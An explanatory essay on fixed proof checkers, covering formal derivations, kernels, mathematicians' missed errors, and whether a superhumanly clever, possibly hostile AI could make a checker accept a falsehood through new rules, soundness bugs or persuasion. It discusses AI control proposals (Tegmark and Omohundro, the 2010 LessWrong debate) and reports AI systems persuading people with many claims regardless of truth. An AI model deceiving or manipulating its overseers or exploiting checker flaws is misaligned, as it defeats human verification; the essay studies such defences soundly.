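# Fixed proof checkers: whether new rules of deduction can make them accept a falsehood, and the cost of trusting nothing else

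## What does a proof checker do?

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a proposed proof of it, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Mathematicians use checkers to verify theorems, and engineers use them to show that software meets its specification. Many checkers are part of larger programs called proof assistants, which also help people write proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are widely used proof assistants.

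A proof checker can be a very simple program, far simpler than whoever supplies the proofs. Standard logic still gives a reason to think that a mind much cleverer than any human mathematician could not get the program to accept a false statement, even with a proof full of mathematics nobody has seen. This holds on three conditions: the logic is consistent, the program implements it correctly, and the formal statement means what its reader thinks it means. The reason depends on exactly what the program does with a proof.

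### Formal systems and derivations

*An Introduction to Proof Theory* (Buss, 1998) distinguishes two meanings of "proof". A social proof is an argument in ordinary language, with symbols and figures where they help, that convinces experts. Nobody can define precisely what counts as one, and the standard changes with the audience and the period. A formal proof is a string of symbols that satisfies exact rules. Buss thinks the two stay close in practice, because mathematicians accept a social proof only if somebody could, in principle, turn it into a formal one. This conversion, called formalisation, has to happen before a checker can start.

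A formal proof is written in a formal system, which is a precise language with a fixed list of axioms and rules of deduction. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a given statement is an axiom, and another for deciding whether a given step is a legitimate use of a rule. A derivation is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or comes from earlier ones by a rule, and the last formula on the list is a theorem of the system. Using the two procedures, a program can decide, for any finite list of formulas, whether it is a derivation, and this is all a proof checker does.

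### A checker run by hand

Propositional logic is the smallest useful example. Letters such as a and b stand for whole sentences, and the arrow → means "if … then". Loria's *Axiomatic system*, a page of logic notes from a computing laboratory in Nancy, has twelve patterns for axioms, of which two are enough for now:

- Scheme 1: α → (β → α)
- Scheme 2: (α → (β → γ)) → ((α → β) → (α → γ))

The Greek letters are slots. Any formula may go into a slot, as long as the same formula goes in everywhere that letter appears. The only rule is modus ponens: from α and α → β, infer β. Here is Loria's derivation of a → a, with every bracket in place:

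1. a → ((b → a) → a), by scheme 1
2. (a → ((b → a) → a)) → ((a → (b → a)) → (a → a)), by scheme 2
3. a → (b → a), by scheme 1
4. (a → (b → a)) → (a → a), by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2
5. a → a, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4

The checker compares line 1 with scheme 1. The line matches with a in the slot α and b → a in the slot β, so it passes. Line 2 matches scheme 2 with a, b → a and a in the three slots, and line 3 matches scheme 1 with a in the slot α and b in the slot β. For line 4, the checker tests whether line 2 consists of line 1, then an arrow, then line 4, and finds that it does. For line 5, it finds that line 4 consists of line 3, then an arrow, then line 5, so it accepts the proof.

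If the last line is changed to "a" and its justification stays the same, the checker rejects the proof. It tests whether line 4 consists of line 3, an arrow and the new line 5, which would make it (a → (b → a)) → a. Line 4 actually ends in a → a, so the two strings differ. If the checker accepted the proof, the same five lines could prove any sentence, including false ones, because a can stand for any sentence. The test doesn't depend on what a means, who wrote the line, or any argument the author gives for the step.

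Human readers are easier to fool with an invalid step. The essay *Proofs, Implications, and Models* works through an old trick that starts from x = y = 1, multiplies both sides by x, subtracts y², factors to get (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y), and cancels x − y to arrive at 2 = 1. Every equation is true until the cancellation, which divides by zero and turns 0 = 0 into 2 = 1. In a formal system, the law of cancellation requires the factor to be nonzero. The derivation would therefore need an earlier line establishing x − y ≠ 0, which cannot be validly derived from x = y = 1.

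Buss briefly explains why the conclusion of a good list can be trusted in propositional logic. Every axiom is a tautology, meaning that it is true however one assigns true and false to its letters, and modus ponens derives only tautologies from tautologies. So every line of every derivation is a tautology, including those not yet written. Every tautology also has a derivation, though this is harder to prove.

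### Checking a proof and finding one

Each test in the hand-run example involved one line and at most two earlier ones. If the proof file lets the program find those earlier lines quickly, the total work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the proof. Carneiro (2019) designed the proof format in *Metamath Zero* around this property. The format descends from Metamath, a language that Norman Megill developed in 1990 and whose basic operation is filling slots, as shown above. Metamath is simple enough that Carneiro counted 17 checkers for it, in almost as many programming languages. Metamath's reference checker took about 8 seconds to check the main library of proofs, while Carneiro's checker took about 195 milliseconds to check a translation of that library, which has more than 34,000 proofs.

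Other proof assistants can take over an hour to compile their standard libraries, though Carneiro calls this comparison unfair. They do more than check proofs, and they also check them differently. Lean's checker sometimes has to run a computation to confirm that two expressions agree, and a short proof can require a long computation, so checking time is linear in the length of the proof only for well-chosen formats. Speed may not be the main attraction of Carneiro's format. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), about a system that uses it, puts more emphasis on a verifier small enough for one person to understand in full.

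Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for whether something is a proof with a test for whether a statement is a theorem. Systems of any real strength usually lack the second test. A program can list every string of symbols in order of length and check whether each one proves the statement. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. If it has none, the program runs forever, and in such systems no general method can tell, for every statement, whether the program will ever stop.

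A limit on length makes the search finite but not practical. The toy derivation above contains 67 symbols from an alphabet of five (two letters, an arrow and two brackets), and there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ strings of that length. Nobody searches by trying every string, and for a → a a truth table with two rows settles the question, but a formula with n distinct letters needs 2ⁿ rows.

Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, asked how much better than blind search a machine could do at finding proofs. Suppose a machine decides whether a formula F has a proof n symbols long, and let φ(n) be the number of steps it needs in the worst case over all formulas. The question is how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine. If it grew only like n or n², machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. One could pick an n so large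 that if the machine found no proof, thinking further about the problem would be pointless. Gödel considered growth that slow quite possible. He also stated that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, which Buss (1995) later proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. That lower bound excludes very little, and the question of an upper bound is closely related to P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

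*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much harder it can be to find a proof than to check one. The project set out to determine which of the 4,694 simplest laws that a binary operation can obey, such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x, imply which others, 22,028,942 questions in all. Whenever one law implies another, a finite chain of substitutions proves it, and checking that chain is routine. But no algorithm can always either find such a chain or show that none exists. Automated tools settled most cases, but the hardest single non-implication took participants several months to establish and formalise, in just over 4,000 lines of Lean. More than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another, and the organisers could accept their work because Lean checked every proof.

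### Truth, provability and three systems

Propositional logic is unusual in that truth and provability coincide. In arithmetic, a statement can be true but not provable in a given system. One example comes from Robinson arithmetic, a very weak system with seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the successor of a number (the next number after it). The statement that no number is its own successor is true of the ordinary numbers. Suppose we add one extra object that is its own successor. With suitable values for sums and products involving this object, all seven axioms still hold, but the statement is false. Whatever follows from the axioms holds wherever they hold, so Robinson arithmetic does not prove the statement. It does not prove the negation either, because its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers and the negation is false of them.

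In a consistent system, one that never proves both a statement and its negation, every statement is in exactly one of three categories. It is provable if it has a derivation, refutable if its negation has one, and independent (also called undecidable in that system) if neither does. A checker's rejection shows only that the submitted list is not a derivation. The statement may still be provable by another list, or it may be refutable or independent.

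The argument about the cleverer mind rests mainly on these definitions. A correct checker accepts a statement only when given a derivation of it. An independent statement has no derivation, so no one can submit one. A refutable statement has a derivation of its negation, so if the statement could also be derived, the system would be inconsistent. Refutable statements include settled falsehoods, whose negations people have already derived and checked.

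Consistency ensures that a correct checker never accepts a statement the system can refute, but ensuring that it never accepts a false statement requires soundness. A system is sound if all its theorems are true under the intended meaning. A sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, Robinson arithmetic stays consistent if we add the axiom that some number is its own successor, as the enlarged collection above shows. Yet a correct checker for this system will accept a one-line proof of the new axiom, which is false.

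If a system with Loria's schemes is inconsistent, its checker will accept a proof of any statement. Suppose the system proves both A and ¬A, where ¬ means "not", and let B be any statement. Scheme 1 and modus ponens give ¬B → A and ¬B → ¬A. From these, another of the schemes, (α → β) → ((α → ¬β) → ¬α), gives ¬¬B, and the scheme ¬¬α → α then gives B.

Three stronger systems matter most in this report. The first is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order system for the natural numbers. It adds induction to Robinson arithmetic, the principle that if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. Induction gives one axiom for each property the language can express, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a checker can recognise each one by a routine comparison with a pattern. Induction also proves the earlier example, that no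 number is its own successor, because 0 is not its own successor, and if x is not, then neither is the number after x.

ZFC, short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the usual foundation of mathematics. Its axioms concern sets, from which mathematicians build numbers, functions and spaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes ZFC as more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, and Metamath now has over 40,000 proofs that start from the ZFC axioms. If PA and ZFC are consistent, each has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that this is true of every consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic.

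Lean uses a type theory instead. Every expression in it has a type, much as a value in a programming language may have the type "integer". A statement is itself a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type, so Lean checks a proof by checking that the expression has the type its author assigned to it. The system looks unlike set theory but is close to it in strength. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino compare it with ZFC plus infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC alone cannot prove they exist. Each system is consistent if the other is, and they prove that both have the same theorems about numbers and sets of numbers.

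### The kernel

Nobody would want to write long proofs in the style of the five lines above, so proof assistants surround the checker with a more comfortable language, libraries, and tactics, which are small programs that search for pieces of a proof. This software is complicated and bound to contain some mistakes, so it is made to produce a complete proof in the bare formal language and pass it to the kernel, the small part of the assistant that does the final checking. Lean's reference manual notes that a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the whole, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time, but the kernel will reject its bad proofs.

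The principle is called the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?* quotes Adam Chlipala's version, in which one can ignore possible bugs in the search for a proof and rely only on a fairly small program that checks the result. Because the checker is small, outsiders can also write their own. Carneiro (2025), in *Lean4Lean*, did so for Lean. The new checker can verify Lean's entire mathematics library, though it takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original. The work also exposed a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept something its logic does not prove.

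Carneiro made the Metamath Zero checker a separate program that shares no memory with the software that builds proofs. The checker reads two files. One lists the axioms and target theorems in a form people can read, and the other contains the proof. Carneiro treats the proof file as possibly malicious input, so nothing in it should make the checker malfunction. Readers still have to trust the checker, the readable file, and their own understanding of what that file means.

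## Why rely on a checker instead of judging the argument?

The usual alternative to a checker is a competent reader. Referees read an author's social proof before publication, and colleagues read it afterwards. This works well most of the time, but readers sometimes accept invalid arguments, especially long ones by respected authors. A checker compares each line with fixed patterns, so the author's reputation doesn't affect the result. Someone who wants to be hard to fool could therefore believe a mathematical claim only when a checker for a well-understood system has accepted a derivation of it. The case for this strict policy depends on how often readers make mistakes and whether anything else catches them.

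### Errors that readers missed

In *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014), a Fields medalist, described a mistake in a paper he wrote in 1992–93, which became part of the groundwork of a field called motivic cohomology. From 1993 on, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated. He found a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and the corrected argument came out in 2006.

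His other mistake lasted longer. He and Michael Kapranov published a theorem in 1989, and Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it failed. Simpson couldn't say which step of their proof was faulty, so it was unclear whose paper contained the mistake. Voevodsky still believed the theorem until the autumn of 2013. In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used To Be*, he calls the theorem "plainly wrong" and says the problem was more than a gap in the proof.

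Voevodsky thought this happened because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and looks like arguments they know to be correct.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, collected older cases. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. The computer-assisted proof of 1976 also had gaps, according to Grayson (2018), and a proof assistant verified a proof in 2005. In another case from the 1979 paper, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to. A third group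 then obtained the American result by a different method.

Referees cannot always verify a proof. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on extensive computation. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, recount that the referees worked on it for three years, then reported that they believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly. The journal published a short version and put the code and data online unreviewed. Hales started a project to check the whole proof formally.

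Such stories don't show how common errors are, and the available estimates come from software that also makes mistakes. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an automated system over more than 65,000 mathematics papers from a preprint archive. It reported errors in 6.1 per cent of 3,720 papers on category theory and 11.4 per cent of papers on dynamical systems. The papers with reported errors included seven by Leonhard Euler. Some of these reports may be false alarms, and some of the preprints were never refereed.

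*To Err Is Human* (2025) used a similar program to find mistakes in published AI research papers, and its results give some idea of how far to trust such tools. Human experts examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 83.2 per cent of them. If Rivin's system were equally reliable, its 6.1 per cent would fall to roughly 5, though any errors it missed would raise the figure again. Mathematical mistakes made up 54 per cent of the total in the AI papers, but that category includes typos in equations as well as invalid proofs.

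A theorem often survives an error in its proof, as all the applications of Voevodsky's faulty lemma did. The extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors. Tanswell and Berg report in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that even the mathematicians involved think the proof contains many errors. They accept the theorem because they expect every error to be "fixable", meaning that experts could correct it easily without substantial new mathematics. They may well be right, but they are judging errors that nobody has found yet.

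### Working on the reader

None of these authors meant to mislead anyone. A reader's judgement is a weaker defence against a persuasive author who wants a false conclusion accepted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and who could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

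The researchers attributed most of this advantage to the number of claims the AI system made. It normally made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Accuracy mattered much less, since true and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

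The conditions in these experiments were quite different from those in mathematics. The participants were members of the public who discussed politics for a median of 14 minutes, whereas a referee has expertise and can spend months on one lemma. The AI systems' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The experiments show people failing to sort true claims from false ones when many plausible claims arrive quickly, but not that an AI system could persuade a specialist to accept a false theorem. Still, a long technical proof also presents its reader with many plausible claims.

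Extra material of this kind has no effect on a checker, which ignores any explanation that comes with a line.

### An argument about Gödel in 2010

In December 2010, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued over whether a checker would still be reliable if the author of a proof were much cleverer than the people who built the checker. Paul Christiano, later a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, had posted *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, in which he assumed that a program could safely check proofs from a hostile superhuman intelligence.

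One commenter replied that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out. The commenter argued that any formal system with enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove, and that a computer program is itself a formal system, so every checker powerful enough to be useful must have inputs it cannot handle. Given such an input, it might hang, crash or even run the attacker's code. Patching the program would, in the commenter's view, only produce a slightly larger system with undecided statements of its own, and a clever enough adversary would find one.

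Several people answered that this confuses finding proofs with checking them. A program that searches for a proof or disproof of a given statement will fail on some statements. A checker also receives the proposed proof, and if the statement is independent, it rejects the proof at the first bad step. One commenter added that Gödel's theorem is about systems whose proofs a computer can check correctly, so it can hardly show that such checking is impossible.

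The replies were right on this point, and Suber warns against the same confusion. It also occurred outside internet forums. Voevodsky recalled that when he became interested in proof assistants around 2000, his conversations with mathematicians about them always drifted to Gödel's theorem, which he thought had nothing to do with the problem.

The objector also argued from experience with software that a program has too many possible inputs to test them all, so there will always be some undiscovered way to break it. One reply was that, by the same reasoning, we could never know that x⁵ + y⁵ = z⁵ has no solution in positive whole numbers, since there are too many numbers to try. Mathematicians settle such questions with a proof that covers every case at once, and a proof about a program can likewise cover every possible input.

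A correct checker is possible, but other commenters asked how anyone could know that the existing ones had no bugs. One first put the chance of a flawless checker at 99.9 per cent, assuming that good programmers make about one error per million lines. After seeing some evidence, the commenter changed the rate to one error per 10,000 lines, which raises the chance of at least one error in a 1,000-line checker from about 0.1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent. Most errors wouldn't let a false proof through, but a hostile author would be looking for one that did. The soundness bug that Carneiro's work later exposed in Lean showed that the worry was reasonable.

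Christiano accepted that nobody can prove once and for all that the underlying proof system is secure. But he believed very strongly that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and wrote that he was "OK risking the universe on that assertion". Most logicians share this belief, though their reasons vary in strength.

### Do theorems become credible through people?

De Millo and colleagues had objected to the whole approach three decades earlier. They mainly criticized program verification, the use of formal proofs to show that software meets its specification, but they began with an account of how mathematics works. They acknowledged that mathematicians make mistakes, but argued that other mathematicians correct them, with almost no help from formal logic.

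On their account, a proof is a message. A mathematician explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft if they find it interesting, and submits it to a journal if the draft survives. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Gauss found at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, and there are now more than fifty. Each new proof or successful use makes a theorem more credible, and after enough of them mathematicians regard it as established.

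A formal verification gets none of this attention, because it is too long and dull to read. De Millo and colleagues concluded that people can only believe it blindly or not at all. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the code met its specification, but not how it would behave in conditions the specification didn't cover. Worse, people who were sure a system could not fail might leave out the safeguards that would limit the damage if it did.

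They also objected on logical grounds that no formal proof can show that a program's specification captures what people want from the program, because the specification is formal and what people want is informal. This objection is correct, and it applies equally to theorems, where the formal statement may differ from what its reader has in mind.

The paper has divided readers ever since. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis chose it for a collection of classic papers, while a colleague of his complained of its "polemical overreach". Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered it in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, has since credited it with excellent observations, but he objects that it contrasted a reasonable engineering approach that used no verification with a version that only the most naive supporters of verification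 defended.

Asperti and colleagues reviewed the arguments thirty years later. De Millo and colleagues had stressed the length of formal proofs, citing an estimate of 2,000 pages for one of Ramanujan's conjectures, even assuming set theory and elementary analysis. Asperti and colleagues compared this to doubts about long computer programs in the early 1950s, when people imagined writing every machine instruction by hand. Compilers took over that work, and nobody now reads the machine code they produce. Proof assistants similarly fill in formal detail, and a formal proof can cite earlier theorems instead of starting from the axioms. By 2009 people had formalised the four-colour theorem, the prime number theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, in tens of thousands of lines each.

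Asperti and colleagues repeated W. D. Maurer's 1979 answer to the problem that a formal specification may not match what the user wants. Showing that a program is correct takes an informal step, from the user's wishes to the specification, and a formal step, from the specification to the program. Neither step is worth much without the other, and a checker does only the formal one.

Trust in a checker also doesn't have to be blind. Nobody reads the 20,000 lines, but many people can read the kernel, write their own version and compare results, as people have done for Metamath and Lean. This is the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues valued, but it focuses on one small program used for every proof, whereas ordinary refereeing has to start again with each paper.

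Voevodsky's mistakes are a good test of the two views. De Millo and colleagues relied on seminars and use in further work to make a theorem credible, but for about six years these failed to expose a false lemma in Voevodsky's work. The 1989 theorem fits their view better. Simpson's counterexample raised enough doubt that other researchers avoided the theorem long before Voevodsky himself gave it up, even though they hadn't worked out what was wrong with the proof. Such doubt is useful, but it is not enough for someone who needs to know whether a particular proof is valid.

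### When an AI system writes the proof

The social process developed around human authors. Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs written by large language models are harder for people to check than proofs written by people. They call this the "reverse centaur" argument. In chess, a centaur is a human player with a computer as assistant, and a reverse centaur is a person who ends up assisting the machine. They stress that language models learn to produce plausible text, and that plausibility is no guide to whether the text is true.

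Current models write far better mathematics than the ones Tanswell and Berg describe, which may make the remaining errors harder to spot. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source language models, notes that such models rarely make surface mistakes. A paper can read well and still have a fundamental fault that takes an expert a long time to find. Clumsy writing or a muddled definition used to alert referees to slow down, but a fluent machine-written paper has fewer of these signs. Voevodsky thought his readers weren't suspicious because his argument resembled correct ones, and language models are very good at producing that resemblance. A formal version avoids this difficulty. *K2-Horizon* mentions a recent AI-assisted proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow that came with a formal version in Lean.

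Tanswell and Berg don't accept that a checker solves the problem, however reliable the models become. They distinguish having good reason to believe a theorem from having a properly mathematical justification for it. An expert's word may provide only the first. Thomas Tymoczko argued similarly in 1979 that because no mathematician had seen the entire proof of the four-colour theorem, belief in it rested partly on what amounted to a computer experiment. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that many traditional proofs also rest on an empirical assumption, that people have done the calculations correctly.

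This reply seems good enough for someone who is only deciding whether to believe a statement, since they need the procedure that is less likely to go wrong. Tanswell and Berg also cite the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who suspects a fault in the computer can run the check again on a different machine, which is much easier than finding new referees for a proof that took the previous ones three years to check.

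## Can new rules of deduction get a falsehood accepted?

Running a check again on a second machine guards against a faulty computer, but not against an author who knows mathematics that nobody else has discovered, perhaps including methods of deduction that no logician has thought of. In *Provably safe systems*, a paper about controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that even such an author cannot make a checker accept a falsehood. They want hardware to run a program only after checking a formal proof that the program meets a safety specification, and they would let an AI system write both the program and the proof. They argue that nobody would have to trust that system, because however intelligent it became, it could not "prove a mathematical falsehood".

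This is almost right as it stands. It depends on a few assumptions, which are easier to see in a step-by-step version.

### The argument in steps

Let C be a claim that the system refutes, such as 2 + 2 = 5 in Peano arithmetic.

1. The checker's verdict depends only on the statement, the submitted derivation and the fixed rules.
2. The checker accepts C only if the submission is a derivation of C under those rules.
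3. The system refutes C, so a derivation of ¬C exists.
4. The system is consistent, so it does not have derivations of both C and ¬C.
5. Therefore no derivation of C exists.
6. Therefore nobody can submit one, and the checker rejects every submission for C.

None of the steps depends on who the author is. Intelligence helps in finding derivations that exist, but it can't find one where none exists, just as the best chess player can't find a mate in two in a position that has none. Step 5 covers every finite list of formulas, including lists that would take a lifetime to read and those based on ideas nobody will have for another thousand years.

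Tegmark and Omohundro write about falsehoods in general, but these steps cover only claims that the system refutes. To rule out every false claim, we must make the stronger assumption that the system is sound.

### Two plus two

Four of the seven axioms for arithmetic in Keller's *Number Theory in Logic* (2005) are enough to refute 2 + 2 = 5. S(x) stands for the successor of x.

- N1: S(x) ≠ 0
- N2: if S(x) = S(y), then x = y
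- N3: x + 0 = x
- N4: x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The numeral 2 is short for S(S(0)), or SS0 with the brackets left out, and 5 is short for SSSSS0. The refutation then goes as follows:

1. SS0 + 0 = SS0, by N3
2. SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0), by N4
3. SS0 + S0 = SSS0, from lines 1 and 2
4. SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0), by N4
5. SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0, from lines 3 and 4
6. 0 ≠ S0, by N1
7. S0 ≠ SS0, from line 6 by N2
8. SS0 ≠ SSS0, from line 7 by N2
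9. SSS0 ≠ SSSS0, from line 8 by N2
10. SSSS0 ≠ SSSSS0, from line 9 by N2
11. SS0 + SS0 ≠ SSSSS0, from lines 5 and 10

Lines 1 to 5 calculate that 2 + 2 is 4, and lines 6 to 10 show that 4 is not 5. Line 7 follows from N2, because if S0 were equal to SS0, then 0 would be equal to S0, which contradicts line 6. The derivation doesn't use induction. A real checker would need some routine extra lines for substituting numbers into the axioms and for the logic of equality. The Open Logic Project, which publishes free logic textbooks, uses the same method to show that Robinson arithmetic proves any two different numerals unequal.

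Metamath has its own proof that 2 + 2 ≠ 5, *Theorem 2p2ne5* (Wheeler, 2017). Wheeler cites George Orwell's *1984*, in which Winston expects the Party to announce one day that two and two make five. The proof has five steps because it uses earlier results such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 < 5, but it depends on 41 axioms and rules, many more than the derivation above. In this library 2 and 4 are complex numbers, so even simple sums depend on a construction of the complex numbers (Metamath Proof Explorer, *Theorem 2p2e4*, 1999).

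Suppose somebody submits a derivation of 2 + 2 = 5 and a correct PA checker accepts it. Anyone could then append the eleven lines to it, producing a single PA derivation that contains both 2 + 2 = 5 and its negation. The submitted proof and line 5 also give 4 = 5, which four uses of N2 reduce to 0 = S0. This directly contradicts N1, by which no successor is 0.

The author would therefore have shown that PA is inconsistent, and the checker would accept any statement, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Conversely, anyone who found a contradiction in PA could turn it into a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 with a few more lines, so forging this proof is as hard as finding a contradiction, apart from a little copying.

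The same is true of every settled falsehood, though the checked derivation of its negation may be much longer than eleven lines.

### Derivable rules

Most new mathematics consists of new definitions, constructions and theorems, and needs no new rules. But an author could propose a rule that is not on the checker's list. The checker would reject any proof that uses it, because no listed rule permits the step. If people added the rule to the list, the effect would depend on what kind of rule it is.

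Some rules only save space. One example is chaining two implications, which means inferring A → C from A → B and B → C. Loria's system does not have this rule, but its two axiom schemes and modus ponens do the same work:

1. A → B, given
2. B → C, given
3. (B → C) → (A → (B → C)), by scheme 1
4. A → (B → C), by modus ponens from lines 2 and 3
5. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)), by scheme 2
6. (A → B) → (A → C), by modus ponens from lines 4 and 5
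7. A → C, by modus ponens from lines 1 and 6

Logicians call such a rule derivable, because the old rules lead from its premises to its conclusion. A strict checker rejects a proof that jumps from lines 1 and 2 to line 7, but accepts it once the author fills in the four lines between. Adding the rule would shorten proofs but give no new theorems, since a program could expand every use of it into the longer form, making a proof at most five times as long. Proof assistants allow similarly short proofs without changing the rules. In a tutorial for a Metamath tool, beginners prove the chaining principle, which the library calls "syl", and later proofs can cite it by name.

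### Admissible rules

Another kind of rule comes from using mathematics to reason about proofs. Derivations are finite strings, so we can code them as numbers and check them by arithmetic. This lets PA express "φ is provable" as the statement that some number codes a PA derivation of φ.

An author might use this to give a short PA proof that a derivation of φ exists, instead of writing out a long derivation. A correct checker would accept this as a proof of "φ is provable", but it would reject φ as the next line, because PA has no rule for going from "φ is provable" to φ.

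In 1971, Rohit Parikh studied the effect of adding this rule. Henk and Pakhomov (2016) explain in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* that Parikh's rule is admissible in PA, meaning that it gives no new theorems, though it makes the proofs of some theorems much shorter.

This depends on an assumption that *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (Visser and Zoethout, 2018) identifies as Σ₁-soundness. A system is Σ₁-sound if every Σ₁ statement it proves is true. A Σ₁ statement says that some number passes a test that a finite calculation can decide. "φ is provable" is a Σ₁ statement because it says that some number codes a derivation of φ, which a finite calculation can check.

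The following argument is slightly adapted from a short proof by Visser and Zoethout. Suppose a proof uses Parikh's rule, and the first use infers φ from "φ is provable". Everything before that step is an ordinary PA derivation, so PA proves "φ is provable". If PA is Σ₁-sound, this statement is true, so φ has an ordinary derivation, which can replace the step. Repeating this for each remaining use of the rule gives an ordinary PA proof of the same theorem. That proof may be far longer than the original, and the argument gives no quick way to find it.

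Parikh's rule is not derivable, however. If it were, we could use PA's own rules to derive φ from the assumption "φ is provable", so PA would prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ. Martin Löb's theorem shows that PA proves this implication only when it already proves φ. PA would therefore prove every φ, including 0 = 1. A formal version of Löb's theorem is the main axiom of GL, the logic of provability described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.

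A derivable rule stays harmless whatever axioms people add, because its expansion still works. Parikh's rule is safe in PA but can become unsafe when the axioms change. Suppose someone adds to PA the axiom "0 = 1 is provable in PA". If PA is consistent, so is the enlarged system, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot refute the new axiom. But the axiom is false, so the enlarged system is not Σ₁-sound. Adding Parikh's rule makes this system inconsistent, because the rule derives 0 = 1 directly from the new axiom.

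Henk and Pakhomov note that PA cannot prove that Parikh's rule adds no new theorems, so anyone who wants to adopt the rule has to rely on reasons from outside PA.

### Valid rules that go beyond the system

Other rules are valid but too strong for the system to imitate. Ordinary induction goes through the numbers in their usual order, but induction also works in other orders, such as all the even numbers followed by all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. If a property holds of a number whenever it holds of every number earlier in this list, then it holds of all numbers. This is valid because one cannot move backwards through the list forever. From an odd number, one can pass only finitely many odd numbers before reaching an even one, and then only finitely many even numbers before reaching 0.

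PA can prove induction along this ordering and along many much longer ones, so these rules are derivable. PA cannot prove induction along an ordering called ε₀ (epsilon-zero), although that induction is also valid, so a PA checker rejects proofs that need it. A checker with induction along ε₀ added as a rule would accept everything the old one did, plus some statements that PA can neither prove nor disprove, including the statement that PA is consistent.

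Such additions have no natural end. Henk and Pakhomov describe a method, going back to Alan Turing, of adding to a system the statement that it is consistent, then doing the same for the enlarged system, and so on. If the first system is strong enough and Σ₁-sound, each new one proves more than the last. Stronger principles can also shorten proofs of statements that a weaker system already proves. According to *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, allowing induction for a somewhat larger class of formulas makes some proofs super-exponentially shorter.

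If Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, a valid new rule cannot prove a claim that PA refutes. Adding a rule leaves the old proofs valid, so the enlarged system still proves 2 + 2 ≠ 5. If it also proved 2 + 2 = 5, it would be inconsistent, and either the new rule or PA itself would be faulty. A method of reasoning that nobody has discovered yet might still answer questions that PA leaves open.

### False rules

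Finally, a proposed rule may be wrong. An example is the rule that if a property holds of the first million numbers, it holds of all numbers. A dishonest author could use it to prove that 1,000,001 is less than itself, because each of the first million numbers is less than 1,000,001.

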